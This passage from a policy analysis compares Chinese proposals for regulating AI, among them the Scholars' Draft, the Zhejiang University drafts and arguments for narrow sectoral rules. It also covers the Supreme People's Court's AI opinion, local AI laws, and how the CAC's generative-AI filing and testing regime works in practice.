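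Several of the drafters explained their thinking two months later at the Beihang University symposium where Zhou Hui defended the Model AI Law. Zhang Linghan described China as a front-runner that is still catching up, and repeated Premier Li Qiang's remark that the greatest insecurity is a failure to develop. Cheng Ying feared that uniform control of all AI would slow the catch-up further. Cheng preferred the approach of a 2023 US executive order (since revoked), which required disclosures only from developers of models stronger than GPT-4, and of the EU's AI Act, which concentrates on general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. Both scholars wanted heavy duties for a few systems and light ones for the rest.

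### How a system becomes critical AI

The few systems with heavy duties are "critical AI". Article 50 lists four kinds:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure, meaning networks and systems that the state regards as vital
- AI with a significant impact on people's life, freedom or dignity
- foundation models that have reached "a certain level" of computing power, parameters and scale of use
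- other AI that laws or administrative regulations specify

Article 50 gives no figure for any of its three measures of a foundation model and does not specify how they combine. If a model must be large on all three, an enormous model that nobody outside the laboratory has used would not count, because scale of use is one of the measures. Zhang's summary in the symposium referred instead to foundation models that reach a certain level of capability, which Article 50 does not mention. Capability is closer to what makes a frontier model dangerous, and a developer can test it before release.

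Officials would probably set the missing figures. Under Article 58, a national coordination mechanism would work with the regulators on rules and standards for critical AI, and under Article 61 the regulators would adjust the grading of AI as the technology changes. They could therefore raise or lower the threshold for foundation models without returning to the legislature, but adding a new kind of critical AI would require a law or a State Council regulation.

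In practice, the regulators decide which systems count as critical AI and announce the results (Article 62). A provider notified of this decision has seven working days to file through a national platform, and the regulator then has 30 working days to record the filing or ask for more material (Article 53). No article requires a developer to report that its model is approaching the threshold, so the regulators would have to find out on their own.

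### The duties that follow

Some duties apply to all AI that the draft covers. Developers and providers must assess a product's risks before offering it and again after significant changes. They must keep the assessment report for three years but need not send it to anyone (Article 42). Providers must put invisible identifiers in AI-generated content (Article 48), and major safety incidents must be reported to the regulator (Article 43).

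Developers and providers of critical AI must do more:

- plan and build security measures together with the system, not afterwards (Article 51)
- set up a dedicated security unit and publish the contact details of the person in charge (Article 52)
- assess the system's risks at least once a year, in-house or through an outside organisation, fix what they find and report to the regulator (Article 54)
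- warn users of risks and give them the means to supervise the system (Article 55)
- keep an emergency plan, and interrupt the system's operation if necessary (Article 56)

Article 62 would also have regulators assess critical AI regularly, inspect and test it at random, commission audits where necessary and run emergency drills.

Critical status also shifts the burden of proof in court. An ordinary provider is liable for damage if it failed to meet its duties under the law. A provider of critical AI is liable unless it can prove that it was not at fault (Article 85), which could be expensive for a company that cannot explain why its model did something. For serious violations of any part of the law, regulators could fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover and suspend its business (Article 82). That ceiling is slightly higher than the one in the Model AI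 Law. But a company with an effective compliance system that cooperates and accepts its punishment may have the penalty reduced or waived (Article 93).

Insurers would do some of the work that a licensing office does in the rival draft. The state would encourage AI companies to buy insurance, and the contract could let the insurer inspect a company's safety, recommend improvements and raise the premium if the company neglected its duties (Articles 26 and 44). However, insurance would be voluntary, and an insurer could not stop a release.

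### Supervision and general-purpose AI

The Scholars' Draft creates no single AI regulator. Under Article 59, existing departments supervise AI within their own fields, and the coordination mechanism in Article 58 guides them. This works well enough for a medical system or a vehicle, but a foundation model belongs to no particular field, and the draft does not name the department that would designate or inspect one. Cheng acknowledged this difficulty in the symposium, citing a British government paper on how poorly general-purpose models fit within any one regulator's responsibilities. He recommended leaving room in the law for new bodies.

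Article 77 deals separately with "general AI", which Article 94 defines as AI with broad cognitive capabilities and uses in multiple fields. The Chinese term can mean either general-purpose AI or artificial general intelligence, and the English translation uses both. If it means general-purpose AI, the article already covers today's leading chatbots. Developers must make general AI safe and trustworthy through "value alignment" (training a system to act in line with human values) and other technical means. They must also regularly assess its safety in light of its risks and capabilities, and report the results to the regulator.

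This duty applies to the developer whether or not the model has been designated as critical AI, so it could cover a frontier model before the model has many users. But the article sets no interval between assessments and no standard that a system must meet, and it does not specify what the regulator should do with an alarming result.

### What the draft exempts

Article 95 entirely exempts personal and family use of AI, scientific research, and free and open-source AI from the law. It leaves military development and use to separate rules from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Han Xuzhi, another co-author, argued in the symposium that military projects could not realistically report to civilian regulators.

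Under Han's definition of research, the law would cover development work if the resulting product reached third parties or the public, but not scientific work that produced no product or service. He wanted to exempt university laboratories from duties on risk assessment and data quality. A company that trained a powerful model only for internal use might try to claim the same exemption.

The open-source exemption matters most for frontier models, because DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have released theirs openly. On a literal reading, a free, downloadable model would be exempt from every duty that applies to critical AI, however large the model. A paid service running on the same model would presumably still be covered.

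### Whether it contains a licence

The Scholars' Draft does not create a licence for AI models. Article 49 requires companies to obtain a licence only where another law or an administrative regulation requires one. Legislators could pass the draft and still add a frontier licence later through either kind of instrument. This opening seems deliberate. Zheng Zhifeng, who helped write the draft, argued in the symposium that an AI law should leave gaps for later legislation and include clauses that refer to it, including on the admission of AI products and services to the market.

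Two articles on particular industries come closer. Article 72 requires anyone who uses AI in medical services to have the licences that the law prescribes. Article 75 requires anyone who tests, launches or operates self-driving vehicles to obtain "appropriate licenses", without referring to another law. But it does not specify the authority, conditions or time limits, as the Administrative Licensing Law requires, so another text would have to supply them.

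As written, the filing for critical AI is not a licence either. No article forbids a provider to operate while the regulator considers its filing, and the regulator has no stated power to refuse it. The regulator could still burden providers with repeated requests for more material, since the draft sets no limit on them.

### Against the negative list

Wang and colleagues contrast the Model AI Law's centralised, precautionary framework with the flexible, tiered system of the Scholars' Draft. The two do differ on regulators, since the Model AI Law relies on one national office and the Scholars' Draft on many departments. The contrast is less convincing for the tiers. Officials might draw finer grades under Article 61, but the Scholars' Draft attaches special duties to only one category, critical AI, just as the Model AI Law singles out only what is on its list. The differences that matter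 to a frontier developer are what triggers the special duties, when the state conducts its review, and the cost.

The Model AI Law's published negative list would let a company check whether it needed a licence before it started work. Under the Scholars' Draft, the company would know for certain only when it received the notice. But Article 50 of the Scholars' Draft names large foundation models in the statute itself, while the Model AI Law leaves the regulator to decide whether to list them. The Scholars' Draft, though lighter, is therefore more certain to cover a closed frontier model, but it would not cover an open one.

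The state would examine a listed system before research and development began. But it would probably not examine a critical foundation model until many people were already using it, because scale of use is part of the test for whether a model is critical. Until then, only the developer would have to check the model.

The running costs look similar, since licence holders and developers of critical AI would both need specialist staff, risk assessments and emergency plans. The Scholars' Draft removes the wait for a licence, the possibility of refusal and the need to reapply after a major upgrade. Those could well cost a frontier developer more than the paperwork. In exchange, the developer bears a heavier burden of proof if somebody sues.

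The advantage is less clear for small companies. Cheng reported in the symposium that small AI firms generally knew little about the existing rules, and warned that treating all firms identically could give large ones a competitive advantage. Cheng proposed simpler filing, fewer items to register and cheaper testing. Yet the Scholars' Draft, which Cheng helped to write, contains no such general relief. It does give small firms help with computing power and data, and it requires regulators to consider a company's size when they set a penalty (Article 83).

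### The Zhejiang University draft

The newer Zhejiang University draft responds to complaints from companies. Four institutes linked to the university launched version 1.0 of the expert draft on 24 September 2026, according to *Zhejiang University's Expert Draft AI Law Released* (Red Star News, 2026). The team had visited more than 20 AI companies in Hangzhou, along with leading internet firms, and had cut the text from 174 articles to 99. In *Zhejiang University Draft AI Law Unveiled* (Caixin, 2026), scholars said the draft addressed three business complaints: duplicated compliance work, too many procedures to complete in advance, and heavy burdens on small and medium-sized firms.

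Its central idea may explain how it would reduce the duplication. Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's institute for digital law, told Red Star News that risk comes from a mismatch among three things, and that the power of the machine is not its source. The draft grades each of them:

| What officials or firms would grade | What counts | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to act | Autonomy, use of tools, continuous operation, power to change digital or physical surroundings | Four, from assistance to autonomous execution |
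| Cognitive maturity | Accuracy, robustness, detection of anomalies, explainability, human takeover, traceability | Four, from basic to highly controlled |
| Task | Severity, likelihood and reversibility of harm, number and vulnerability of people affected | Three: low, general and high impact |

Supervision, access to particular uses, and liability would then all depend on one set of grades. In principle, this could replace several overlapping reviews. A system that did poorly would not necessarily leave the market, because its operator could give it easier tasks. Sun's example was medical imaging, where AI can read large numbers of scans quickly but should not handle the hardest diagnoses alone.

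On prior approval, Sun spoke of "graded access", with a different threshold for each grade. This could mean official approval for the riskiest uses, or an assessment that a company carries out itself before deployment. Red Star News did not mention a licence. Sun insisted that one "entrance exam" would not be enough, because models change after release. The draft requires an assessment of the particular version, use and environment, and a new one when the system or the task changes. That could mean fewer procedures before launch and more afterwards.

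Nobody could develop, deploy or use certain applications, whatever their grade. Tasks that affect life and health, personal freedom, employment, law enforcement or public safety, among others, would be presumed high-impact.

The account contains no special rule for frontier models, and such a rule would be hard to reconcile with the theory. Sun would grade a system by the greatest harm it could cause, however advanced its technology. A capable model could still face strict control if somebody gave it autonomy and a high-impact task. But a general-purpose model has no fixed task when its developer releases it, so an assessor would have to consider a vast range of possible uses or wait until other companies had chosen theirs. Misuse is even harder to assess, because criminals will not submit their intended uses for an assessment of fit. Sun conceded that the team still had to work out how to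 test cognitive maturity and how large a gap would count as a mismatch.

Version 2.0 followed on 7 November. Hangzhou Net's *Breaking AI's "Walled Gardens"* (2026) reported that speakers at its launch forum broadly agreed that AI legislation should serve the industry's development. The new provisions concern AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a user. Yang Feng's *Zhejiang University Releases Version 2.0 of Its Draft AI Law* (2026) described detailed rules on what an agent may do but no licence for the model behind it. An agent could have only the permissions its task required. It would need a person's confirmation, or limits the user had set beforehand, to transfer money, delete important data or take other actions that might do serious or irreversible damage. Companies would have to prevent outsiders from taking over an agent or feeding it instructions hidden in outside content.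 Each company in the chain, including the model provider, would be responsible for the part it controlled.

These rules require a check before a dangerous act, but the user performs it, so it offers no protection against a user who wants to cause the damage.

### Whether duties without a gate come too late

A regulator that first examines a model after release can limit the harm or punish the company, but it can no longer prevent the release. This is the basis of Zhou Hui's case for supervising listed activities in advance.

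Suppose a company develops a closed model that could help an attacker disable a power grid. Under the Scholars' Draft, the company must assess the risks before release but need not send the report to the regulator. If the model then attracts enough users to become critical AI, the regulator sends a notice and the company has seven working days to file. The company's first yearly assessment might follow months later. Article 77 could produce an earlier report to the regulator, but it sets no date. An official who knew of the danger would have some power to act, since Articles 7 and 41 require companies to keep their products safe and Article 82 allows suspension for serious violations, but nothing guarantees that the official would know in time.

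Zhang answered that AI's development is too uncertain for fixed controls, so regulators should revise their grades as the technology changes and use monitoring, warnings and emergency plans to deal with risks that nobody foresaw. This is a fair criticism of a negative list, which can contain only dangers its drafters have already thought of. Zhao Jingwu, another author of the Scholars' Draft, and the computer scientist Zhou Ruijue took almost the opposite view of the facts. They wrote in May 2024 that even after the arrival of stronger systems such as Sora and Claude, the risks had become fairly stable and had not gone far beyond what legislators imagined. That judgement has not held up well. By late 2026 the Zhejiang team thought agents needed a whole set of new rules, including safeguards against malicious takeover.

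Zhang's approach suits harms that build up gradually and that a company can correct, such as biased decisions or false content. It is much weaker against a single irreversible disaster, because an emergency plan takes effect only after the damage has begun. Anyone who shares Zhang's premise that slow development is itself a danger may accept that risk, but the symposium papers do not compare the two dangers.

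A licence would not necessarily do better, because the officials who granted it would also depend heavily on the developer's own safety report. But they would read the report before release and could refuse permission. The Scholars' Draft could gain part of this advantage if it required developers of large models to submit their Article 42 assessments before release and allowed the regulator to order a pause. If regulators used the pause routinely, it would in effect become a licence, and the statute would then have to create it explicitly.

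Even that change would have no effect on open models unless legislators also narrowed the exemption in Article 95. Han defended the exemption by arguing that the provider of an open model cannot effectively control how others use it. But that lack of control also means that release is the last point at which the developer or the state could prevent misuse.

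## The case for narrow rules first

Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Academy of Social Sciences, wants more narrow rules first. He thinks legislators have more to learn about AI before they write a general statute, while both groups of drafters believe legislators already know enough to write one.

In his July 2026 interview with Legal Daily, Zhi said legislators should start with "small, quick and nimble" rules on particular problems and write a national AI law later. He said they first need to understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how the existing rules and supervision are working. How industries use AI should determine what the law regulates and how strictly.

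These conditions are sensible, but Zhi gave no test for when legislators have met them. The first is the hardest to meet, because each new generation of models can overturn what people thought they knew about the technology. If read strictly, that condition could postpone a statute indefinitely.

His first priority for the next three to five years is training data, where he thinks the lack of rules holds the industry back most. He wants the law to settle which data developers may use, who owns it and how the proceeds are shared. He would also improve the systems for filing algorithms, disclosing information about them and assessing their safety. His next priorities are dividing liability among developers, providers and users, and defining China's part in international governance. Only the work on filing and assessment bears directly on whether a dangerous model reaches the public.

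Dai Xin, a deputy dean of Peking University's law school, proposed something closer to a compromise in the same interview. He wanted legislation to focus on a framework for who decides each kind of question and by what procedure. Such a statute could be short and would probably go out of date slowly. It could also name the body that may license a model without trying to describe every risk in advance.

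### Why a general law might fail

Zhi's main objection to an early general law is that AI has too many different uses. A law covering all of them would contain only empty principles, while a rule for one industry can be precise.

Ding Xiaodong of Renmin University developed this argument in *The Legal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), a critique of the EU's AI Act. The Act sorts AI into prohibited, high, limited and minimal risk, and has special rules for large models. Ding considered this grading unscientific and rigid, and blamed the EU's wish to regulate all AI risk uniformly. He wants China to regulate the businesses that use AI or the products that contain it, depending on the setting. Where a private company causes harm, he would rely mainly on lawsuits.

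But Ding made an exception for national security and major public safety. He accepted direct regulation of AI systems and their providers in those areas, with self-regulation elsewhere. A licence confined to the most dangerous models would fit this exception, which closely resembles the first ground for a licence in the Administrative Licensing Law. His argument is therefore stronger against a single law for all AI than against a frontier licence.

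Sun Xiaoxia, who leads the Zhejiang University draft, warned in *China's AI Legislation: From Preventing Risk to Seeking Fit* (2026) that classifying AI by use may leave highly autonomous systems too lightly regulated, because their risks cross many fields. Sun still shares the suspicion of early, strict rules and thinks "risk anxiety" should not dominate legislation. People imagine bias, job losses, privacy leaks and superintelligence arriving together, Sun argued, although several risks are less likely to occur together than any one of them alone. That is correct, but it is a weak objection to licensing frontier models, since a single catastrophic risk could justify a licence.

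Another objection to a comprehensive law is that AI changes quickly. Yao Xu, a governance researcher interviewed in Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), said that the wider effects of a new technology may take about ten years to become visible. A law written in a hurry may fall behind. Yao called a comprehensive law "by no means the best path" and pointed to the EU, which in 2025 proposed to relax its limits on the use of training data. He would adjust China's existing rules in small, fast steps, though he thought the EU's risk tiers were worth trying.

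In *The Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025), Mei Xiaying of the University of International Business and Economics argues that current ideas of transparency, accountability and explainability for algorithms do not yet form a coherent theory, and will not until researchers can see inside the "black box" of deep learning. If Mei is right, developers could not yet comply with a law that required every model to be explainable.

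Drafters can keep a law from becoming outdated by leaving the details to a regulator, but this makes the law vague, a fault critics found in the Model AI Law's negative list. Small sectoral rules partly avoid this problem because officials can make them specific and replace them quickly.

The last argument for delay is competition with the United States. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor now at the University of Southern California, explained its appeal in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). American limits on chip exports had intensified the rivalry, and China's economy was in a slump. The Chinese government was also an investor in AI, a supplier of data and a customer. Zhang concluded that the government had little incentive to regulate strictly, and that leniency could give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

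This argument would still apply after legislators had met all of Zhi's conditions, because it does not depend on ignorance about AI. A government that delayed mainly for competitive reasons might never find the right time for a strict law.

The views of the legislature's own staff are less clear. Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, signalled a tailored approach in an article, according to MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026). That could mean a series of narrow rules, but a national statute could be tailored too.

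### Waiting for a trigger

China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 uses the term "trigger-based regulation" for part of this approach. Angela Zhang explained the idea in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum of expert comments. Regulators let a technology spread without trying to write complete rules for it, then intervene quickly when concrete risks emerge. In practice, she wrote, the state often puts off sweeping action until problems are "highly visible, systematic, and politically salient". She credited this tolerance with helping China's internet economy grow in its early years, and thought the state was now treating generative AI similarly.

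The plan also calls for "sandbox regulation", in which the state moves first. Her example is self-driving cars. The old traffic laws did not allow for a car without a driver, so officials opened limited zones for trials and gradually added rules on liability, insurance and technical standards. By her count, robotaxis had reached more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six US cities that had commercial services. The need to change the law first helps explain why legislators are considering a test for self-driving cars but not for frontier models, which a laboratory can train without such a change.

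Angela Zhang acknowledges that waiting for a trigger has a drawback, because sharp swings in regulation can frighten investors and entrepreneurs. Her example is the crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022, when agencies quickly brought prominent cases and imposed penalties. In her 2024 article, she argued that the erratic policy had discouraged investment and kept new firms out of consumer technology. A developer that welcomes the lack of a statute today therefore risks a much harsher intervention later.

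The method also works only if officials can see the trigger. Fraud with cloned voices produces complaints, so officials will hear of it early. A model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon might appear only in the developer's own tests. Unless the developer has to report such results, the first visible sign could be an attack. Regulators could solve this by making certain test results the trigger and requiring developers to disclose them, but they would need that rule in place before the danger appeared.

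### The Cybersecurity Law amendment

Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law is the clearest product of the narrow path in national law. The Standing Committee added it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the first paragraph of Article 20, along with a Guangming Daily article about the law. Under that paragraph, the state is to support research, develop training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, strengthen risk monitoring and supervision, and promote the use of AI.

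The state is responsible for all these tasks. The paragraph does not require a frontier developer to test a model, report a danger or delay a release, and it sets no penalty. It could help an agency justify closer monitoring, but on its own it would not stop a dangerous model.

Supporters value the paragraph because it has the force of statute. Zou Xuegeng of the China University of Political Science and Law, whose article Cowhig translated, argued that it confirms in statute a balance between development and security that had previously rested on lower-ranking rules. Zhi likewise called the new provisions a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI.

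Hung Chin-fu, a political scientist at National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan, was much more critical in *Assessing China's Inclusion of AI in the Cybersecurity Law* (2026). Hung objected that Article 20 contains no right to privacy or information and no way to challenge a decision, and argued that the article serves national security and regime stability. The wording supports at least the complaint about missing rights. It gives officials a mandate, but citizens and companies could not use it to predict how officials will act.

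### The Supreme People's Court opinion

Judges cannot wait for a statute, because people are already suing over AI. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court published its first rules for AI disputes, a 24-article opinion. In *Supreme People's Court Issues Opinion on AI Disputes* (2026), the court explained that it had relied on existing statutes, such as the Civil Code and the Copyright Law, because China had no dedicated AI law. It left out questions on which it could not find a consensus.

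Under the basic rule, somebody harmed by AI must normally show that the defendant was at fault, unless a statute sets a stricter standard. The court wanted to avoid discouraging innovation with heavy liability while the industry was young, according to People's Daily's *Balancing Personal Information Rights and the AI Industry* (2026). Legislators could therefore still adopt the Scholars' Draft's heavier burden of proof for critical AI.

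Other rules are more demanding. A provider is liable if its generative AI service produces content that damages someone's reputation or privacy and it fails to act in time after the victim complains. A victim facing damage that would be hard to repair can ask a court for an injunction ordering the provider to take prompt measures. A court official gave the example of a person whose face was put into fake sexual material.

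Copyright cases could even show judges how a company built its model. The copyright holder must first show that the disputed content was generated by the AI and closely resembles the original work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data, training process and how the model operates. Judge Li Jian explained in China Youth Daily's *Supreme People's Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (2026) that outsiders cannot obtain this evidence themselves. But the court did not decide whether developers may train on copyrighted works without permission, because opinions differed too widely.

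The opinion only partly addresses Zhi's first priority, training data. Developers may generally train on personal information that is already lawfully public, within reasonable limits and unless the person has refused. The rules for training on books, pictures and music remain unclear.

The opinion is also lenient towards open source. *People First, AI for Good* (People's Court Daily, 2026) reported that courts may find a developer not liable if it provided free, open-source code modules and publicly explained their functions and safety risks. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University defended the exemption in China Central Television's *A Yardstick for AI Disputes* (2026), arguing that such a developer charges nothing and cannot control later use. He also said the main dispute during drafting was over the fear that rules would obstruct the industry. Judges may have to decide whether "code modules"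 include a model's weights, the trained numbers that people download when a company releases an open model.

According to People's Court Daily's *Technology Is No "Exemption Card"* (2026), the senior judges on the court's adjudication committee wanted to restrain the drive for profit and make companies take more responsibility for safety, rather than let developers escape responsibility altogether. Lower courts have already decided cases both ways, clearing one provider over a false statement by its AI and holding another liable after an AI invented criminal accusations. Zhi wants legislators to draw on this sort of experience.

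The threat of a lawsuit may encourage a company to test a frontier model more carefully. But it is a weak deterrent if nobody can trace the damage to the model, or if the damage is far greater than the company could pay. Courts also hear a case only when somebody brings one, so they don't routinely check models before release.

### Local AI laws

Local legislatures have moved faster than the national one. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI laws in 2022, and Outlook reported in October 2026 that many more were on the way.

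| Place | Stage in mid-October 2026 | Some of the contents |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen and Shanghai | Passed in 2022 | Assessment in advance for high-risk uses; disclosure in advance and control afterwards for others |
| Guangzhou | Third review due soon | A revised draft on promoting AI development |
| Jiangsu | At first review | A duty to explain certain algorithmic decisions in fields such as health, finance and justice |
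| Nanjing | At first review | Limited trials for new technology whose risks are uncertain |
| Xiamen | At first review | Resident AI advisers to help plan projects and give technical guidance |
| Hangzhou | First review due soon | Limited trials, checks on the fairness of algorithms, and a chapter on open source |

All the new drafts are "promotion" laws, and many of their provisions concern computing power, data, investment and new uses for AI. But Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law told Outlook that they contain firmer safety rules than the 2022 laws. The Jiangsu, Wuxi and Hangzhou drafts, for example, would require providers of generative AI to prevent illegal output and prepare for emergencies.

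Hangzhou's law could matter most for frontier models, because DeepSeek is based there. Dong Yulan, a city official, said the level of supervision should depend on the use, the system's level of intelligence and a prior risk assessment. This approach comes closer to the source of frontier risk than classifying systems by use alone. A city can also test a form of assessment that national officials could later adopt.

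Local rules also have clear limits. Since a city cannot use a licence to keep out firms from elsewhere, a developer could avoid strict local rules by moving. A city would also be reluctant to drive away a company it had spent years trying to attract. The experts and local officials Outlook interviewed agreed that liability, citizens' rights and governance across regions need national law.

### What could go wrong while China waits

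Angela Zhang gave the most serious warning against delay in a 2024 article. She argued that the leniency that helps Chinese firms in the short term could let regulation fall so far behind that it leads to an accident or even a disaster. She did not cite a Chinese AI disaster to support this prediction, but her account of the government's incentives makes it plausible. If the state benefits from AI's growth and AI's harms do not yet threaten political stability, officials have reason to wait until a harm becomes too large to ignore.

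She also claimed that China's recent AI legislation offered the public little protection. That is less true now for ordinary harms, since the court's opinion gives clearer remedies to a person whose voice or face has been copied. Her claim still holds for a catastrophic failure of a frontier model.

Narrow rules also have a more immediate drawback. Yu Fei, a vice-president of the China University of Political Science and Law, argued in Beijing News's *How Can the Rule of Law Protect AI Development?* (2026) for systematic legislation, because scattered rules, inconsistent standards and unclear liability add to companies' compliance burden. A company that has to follow a dozen separate texts may find them burdensome, even though supporters of narrow rules want to spare companies heavy duties.

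Zhi recommends moving the CAC's filing and assessment rules to a higher legal level before passing any general statute. He does not call for a licence, but higher-ranking rules could create one. Their drafters would not need a complete theory of AI, because regulators have already spent years running the checks. China could therefore give itself the legal means to license frontier models before passing a comprehensive statute.

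## The view that China already licenses models

Another view goes further than Zhi's and treats the CAC's filing rules as a licence already. A company can't offer a chatbot to the Chinese public until the CAC accepts its filing, so on this view a licence in an AI law would mostly rename an existing requirement. The title of Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) applies this claim to frontier models, implying that the Chinese state could already block the release of a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, is known for its skill at finding security flaws.

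The claim that China already licenses models is about how the filing requirement works in practice. Legally, the CAC cannot create a licence through its own rules, and the State Council has forbidden ministries to disguise a licence as a filing. If the filing works as a licence, the CAC may have had no power to create it.

### The route to the public

The main text is the Interim Measures on generative AI, which the CAC and six other departments issued in July 2023. According to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), they apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface that other companies build on.

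Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size, test it and let its own staff use it without filing anything under the Measures. *A Full Analysis of China's AI Regulations* (2026), by the law firm Han Kun, also treats research and internal use as outside the rules.

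Under Article 17, the provider of a public service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms. The Measures do not define the quoted phrase, but a chatbot that answers questions from millions of people would be hard to exclude.

The CAC had first proposed something closer to a licence. Its draft of April 2023 required every provider to apply to the CAC for a security assessment before offering a service to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The final text covers fewer providers and uses a weaker verb. The Chinese text of Article 17 requires the provider to "carry out" an assessment and does not mention the CAC's consent, although the Library of Congress describes both versions as a duty to apply.

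The algorithm filing, which follows the CAC's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, is on paper a notification after launch. The provider files within 10 working days of starting the service, and the regulator has 30 working days to record a complete filing and publish its number. If papers are missing, the regulator does not record the filing and must explain why within the same 30 working days. The Model AI Law sets the same two time limits for unlisted AI.

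Companies must also submit a generative AI filing, which Article 17 does not mention. They submit it through the local CAC office, and the national CAC completes the process. Han Kun lists the filing as a duty alongside the security assessment, and the CAC describes it as a way of applying the Interim Measures. The filing probably grew out of the assessment. People who say that China already licenses models are referring to this filing.

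An app that only calls a filed model through an interface needs just a registration with the local CAC office. Once running, it must display the model's name and either the model's filing number or the app's own *shangxian* ("going online") number. That term suggests the office may be doing more than keeping a register.

The filing requirement also covers models that run on a user's own device. The law firm Merits & Tree, in *Artificial Intelligence Monthly* (July 2026), names seven phone-based services whose filings the CAC announced on 15 July. Apple's and Samsung's were among them, so foreign brands have to file too.

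### The tests

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, published in April 2025, turns the general aims of the Measures into tests. It covers 31 categories of risk, grouped under content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) explains that the standard applies from the collection of training data, through testing, to monitoring after launch. The "T" in its number marks a recommended standard, so falling short of it does not in itself break the law, but a company that wants the CAC to accept its filing has good reason to comply.

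The standard sets numerical thresholds. Its predecessor, a technical document called TC260-003 that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, shows how such thresholds work. It also had 31 categories of risk, and it set these minimums:

| What the provider checks | Size of the check | Result required in the 2024 document |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 random samples | At least 96% acceptable |
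| Training data, by keyword and by classifier | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The requirement in the last row prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and national heroes, so it has to discuss these subjects acceptably.

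The pass marks suit the harms the drafters had in mind. If one answer in ten is biased or misleading, the provider can correct the fault and few people will have suffered much. A 90% pass mark would be useless for instructions on making a nerve agent, because a single complete answer could be enough to make one.

### When the CAC does not accept a filing

The Interim Measures set no deadline for deciding on a generative AI filing, list no grounds for rejecting one and provide no procedure for appeal. The 2022 algorithm rules require reasons for declining a filing, but the only ground they list is incomplete paperwork. A company whose generative AI filing stalls therefore cannot tell from the Measures what the CAC must do next or by when.

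The consequences of launching anyway are clearer. Under Article 21, regulators first apply the penalties in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. If those laws set no penalty, regulators may warn or publicly criticise the provider, or order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they must order it to suspend the service. Under Article 20, the CAC can have other agencies block a service from abroad that breaks the rules.

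Private companies also check filings. Huawei now checks for its app store whether generative AI apps have completed theirs, according to a CAC statement that Xinhua carried in July 2026. A developer without a filing number could therefore lose its main route to customers before any official imposes a penalty.

Together, these pressures make the filing a condition of doing business at scale. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues describe the system as one of "formal reviews before release", which matches the practice but goes further than the wording of Article 17.

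### How many services get through

The CAC publishes the number of completed filings every two months. The latest notice, *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026*, came out on 20 November. The business news outlet Yicai reported the two previous counts in *988 Generative AI Services Filed by 30 June* (2026) and *124 More Generative AI Services Filed in July and August* (2026).

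| Date in 2026 | Services filed, total | New in two months | Apps registered locally, total | New in two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 988 | 120 | 598 | 68 |
| 31 August | 1,112 | 124 | 731 | 133 |
| 31 October | 1,245 | 133 | 955 | 224 |

The pace of filings has risen sharply over the year. China Daily put the total at just over 700 in late December 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records that the CAC completed only 48 in January and February, although the Spring Festival holiday fell in that period. By the autumn, the CAC was completing about two a day.

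The CAC admits two services a day, so it is not keeping the industry closed. But the totals cannot show how strict it is, because its notice leaves out rejected, withdrawn and pending applications. If 150 companies applied in September and October, the CAC accepted most of them, but if 1,500 applied, it accepted fewer than a tenth.

Evidence on waiting times is just as thin. At a press conference in February 2026, Beijing officials said they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies one-to-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That is about the maximum the Model AI Law would allow for a full licence. The figure covers a good part of the industry, since Beijing accounted for 325 filings by 28 October, about a quarter of the national total, according to Qianlong's *Beijing Adds Six Filed Generative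 AI Services* (2026). Companies in places with less experienced offices may wait longer.

Apple is a more extreme case. It launched its AI features in the United States in October 2024, more than 20 months before the CAC announced the Chinese filing. Apple spent some of that time finding a Chinese partner, so the gap does not measure how fast the CAC works.

According to the November notice, the CAC recorded a change to the filed information of just one service in September and October, when more than 1,100 were already on the list. Chinese companies update their models far more often than that. They may file some major versions as new services, but they evidently release most upgrades without amending a filing. The CAC seems to check a service when it enters the market and to rely on other kinds of supervision afterwards. Under the Model AI Law, however, licence holders would have to reapply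 after some upgrades.

### The 2026 campaign

In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against what it called disorder in AI applications. According to its report on the first phase, carried by Xinhua on 6 July, local offices had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. They had also removed more than 6 million pieces of illegal content and nine open-source datasets.

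The first breach on the campaign's list was failure to file or register a model. The others were weak safety filters, the poisoning of AI systems with bad data, and missing labels on AI-generated content. The CAC did not publish a breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 14,000 products lacked a filing. It also did not explain what "dealt with" meant in each case.

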